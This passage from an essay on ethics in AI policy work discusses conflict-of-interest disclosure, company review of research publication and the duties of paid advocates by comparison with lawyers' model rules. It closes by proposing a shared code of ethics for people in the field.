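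The first three rules lapse when a person changes jobs. The last two cover far more people, but they apply to civil servants and lawyers whatever subject they work on. An official who tests models at the AI Security Institute has a duty not to ignore inconvenient facts, but that duty would end if the official moved to GovAI or Anthropic. The strongest ethical rules in AI policy therefore come from older occupations, and people outside those occupations have only their employer's policies and their own conscience to guide them.

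Disclosure is the most common rule and also the weakest. It lets readers know about a conflict of interest, but keeping the person out of a decision takes a separate rule. Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, mentions in a footnote to the annual letter that his wife works for MATS, a training programme for safety researchers that Coefficient Giving funds. That is more open than many foundations would be.

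Publication rules affect independence even more directly. A former OpenAI employee described the company's review process to Transformer as an "enormous apparatus" in which policy, communications and legal staff combed through research for unflattering implications. Another former researcher there said claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its drawbacks. These accounts are unconfirmed, but they fit Brundage's complaint that he could not easily publish everything he wanted to. If the accounts are accurate, OpenAI's policy staff were enforcing their employer's interest against researchers, which is the opposite of what a common professional standard would require.

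### Paid advocates and the example of lawyers

Some would say that no code of ethics could fix this, because many people in AI policy are paid to persuade. A company can hire a lobbyist who will defend its position, and a foundation can fund an institute that shares its fears. Wilensky had a similar worry when he placed public relations at the bottom of his scale.

Lawyers argue for whoever pays them, yet law is widely accepted as a profession. This is tolerable because there are limits on what the person paying can demand. Under the American Bar Association's model rules, which most states follow with changes, someone who pays for another person's lawyer may not direct that lawyer's judgement. A lawyer may not knowingly make a false statement to a court, and must correct an important one made earlier, even if that means revealing something the client wanted kept secret. A lawyer who breaks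 these rules can lose the right to practise.

The model rules also cover some policy work. Rule 3.9 extends much of the duty of honesty to lawyers who represent a client at an official legislative hearing. If a lawyer and a former campaign manager testified for an AI company in a state that has adopted the rule, and both knowingly left a false claim about a model's safety uncorrected, the state's bar could discipline the lawyer. The campaign manager might face prosecution if the false statement amounted to a crime, but would have no professional body to answer to.

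The objection fails in principle, since paid advocacy is compatible with being a profession. But the comparison with lawyers still counts against AI policy as it is now, because its advocates lack the duties that make lawyers' advocacy professional. They may need such duties more than lawyers do, because a court hears both sides before a judge who knows the rules of evidence, whereas a lobbyist may explain a model's risks to a legislator's aide with nobody from the other side in the room.

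People who work in AI policy could conceivably share a modest code of ethics. It could require them to disclose who pays them, correct false statements about what a model can do, and not suppress results because a funder dislikes them. An AI Now researcher and an OpenAI lobbyist could both sign it without agreeing on any bill. Haas distinguished a profession's ethics from those of an epistemic community in the same way, by whether they require agreement on policy. Legislatures could give the code some force by requiring witnesses to accept it before they testify.

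The code would also have to protect people who follow it, as European law protects data protection officers. A policy researcher whose institute loses a grant over an unwelcome finding currently has nobody to appeal to.
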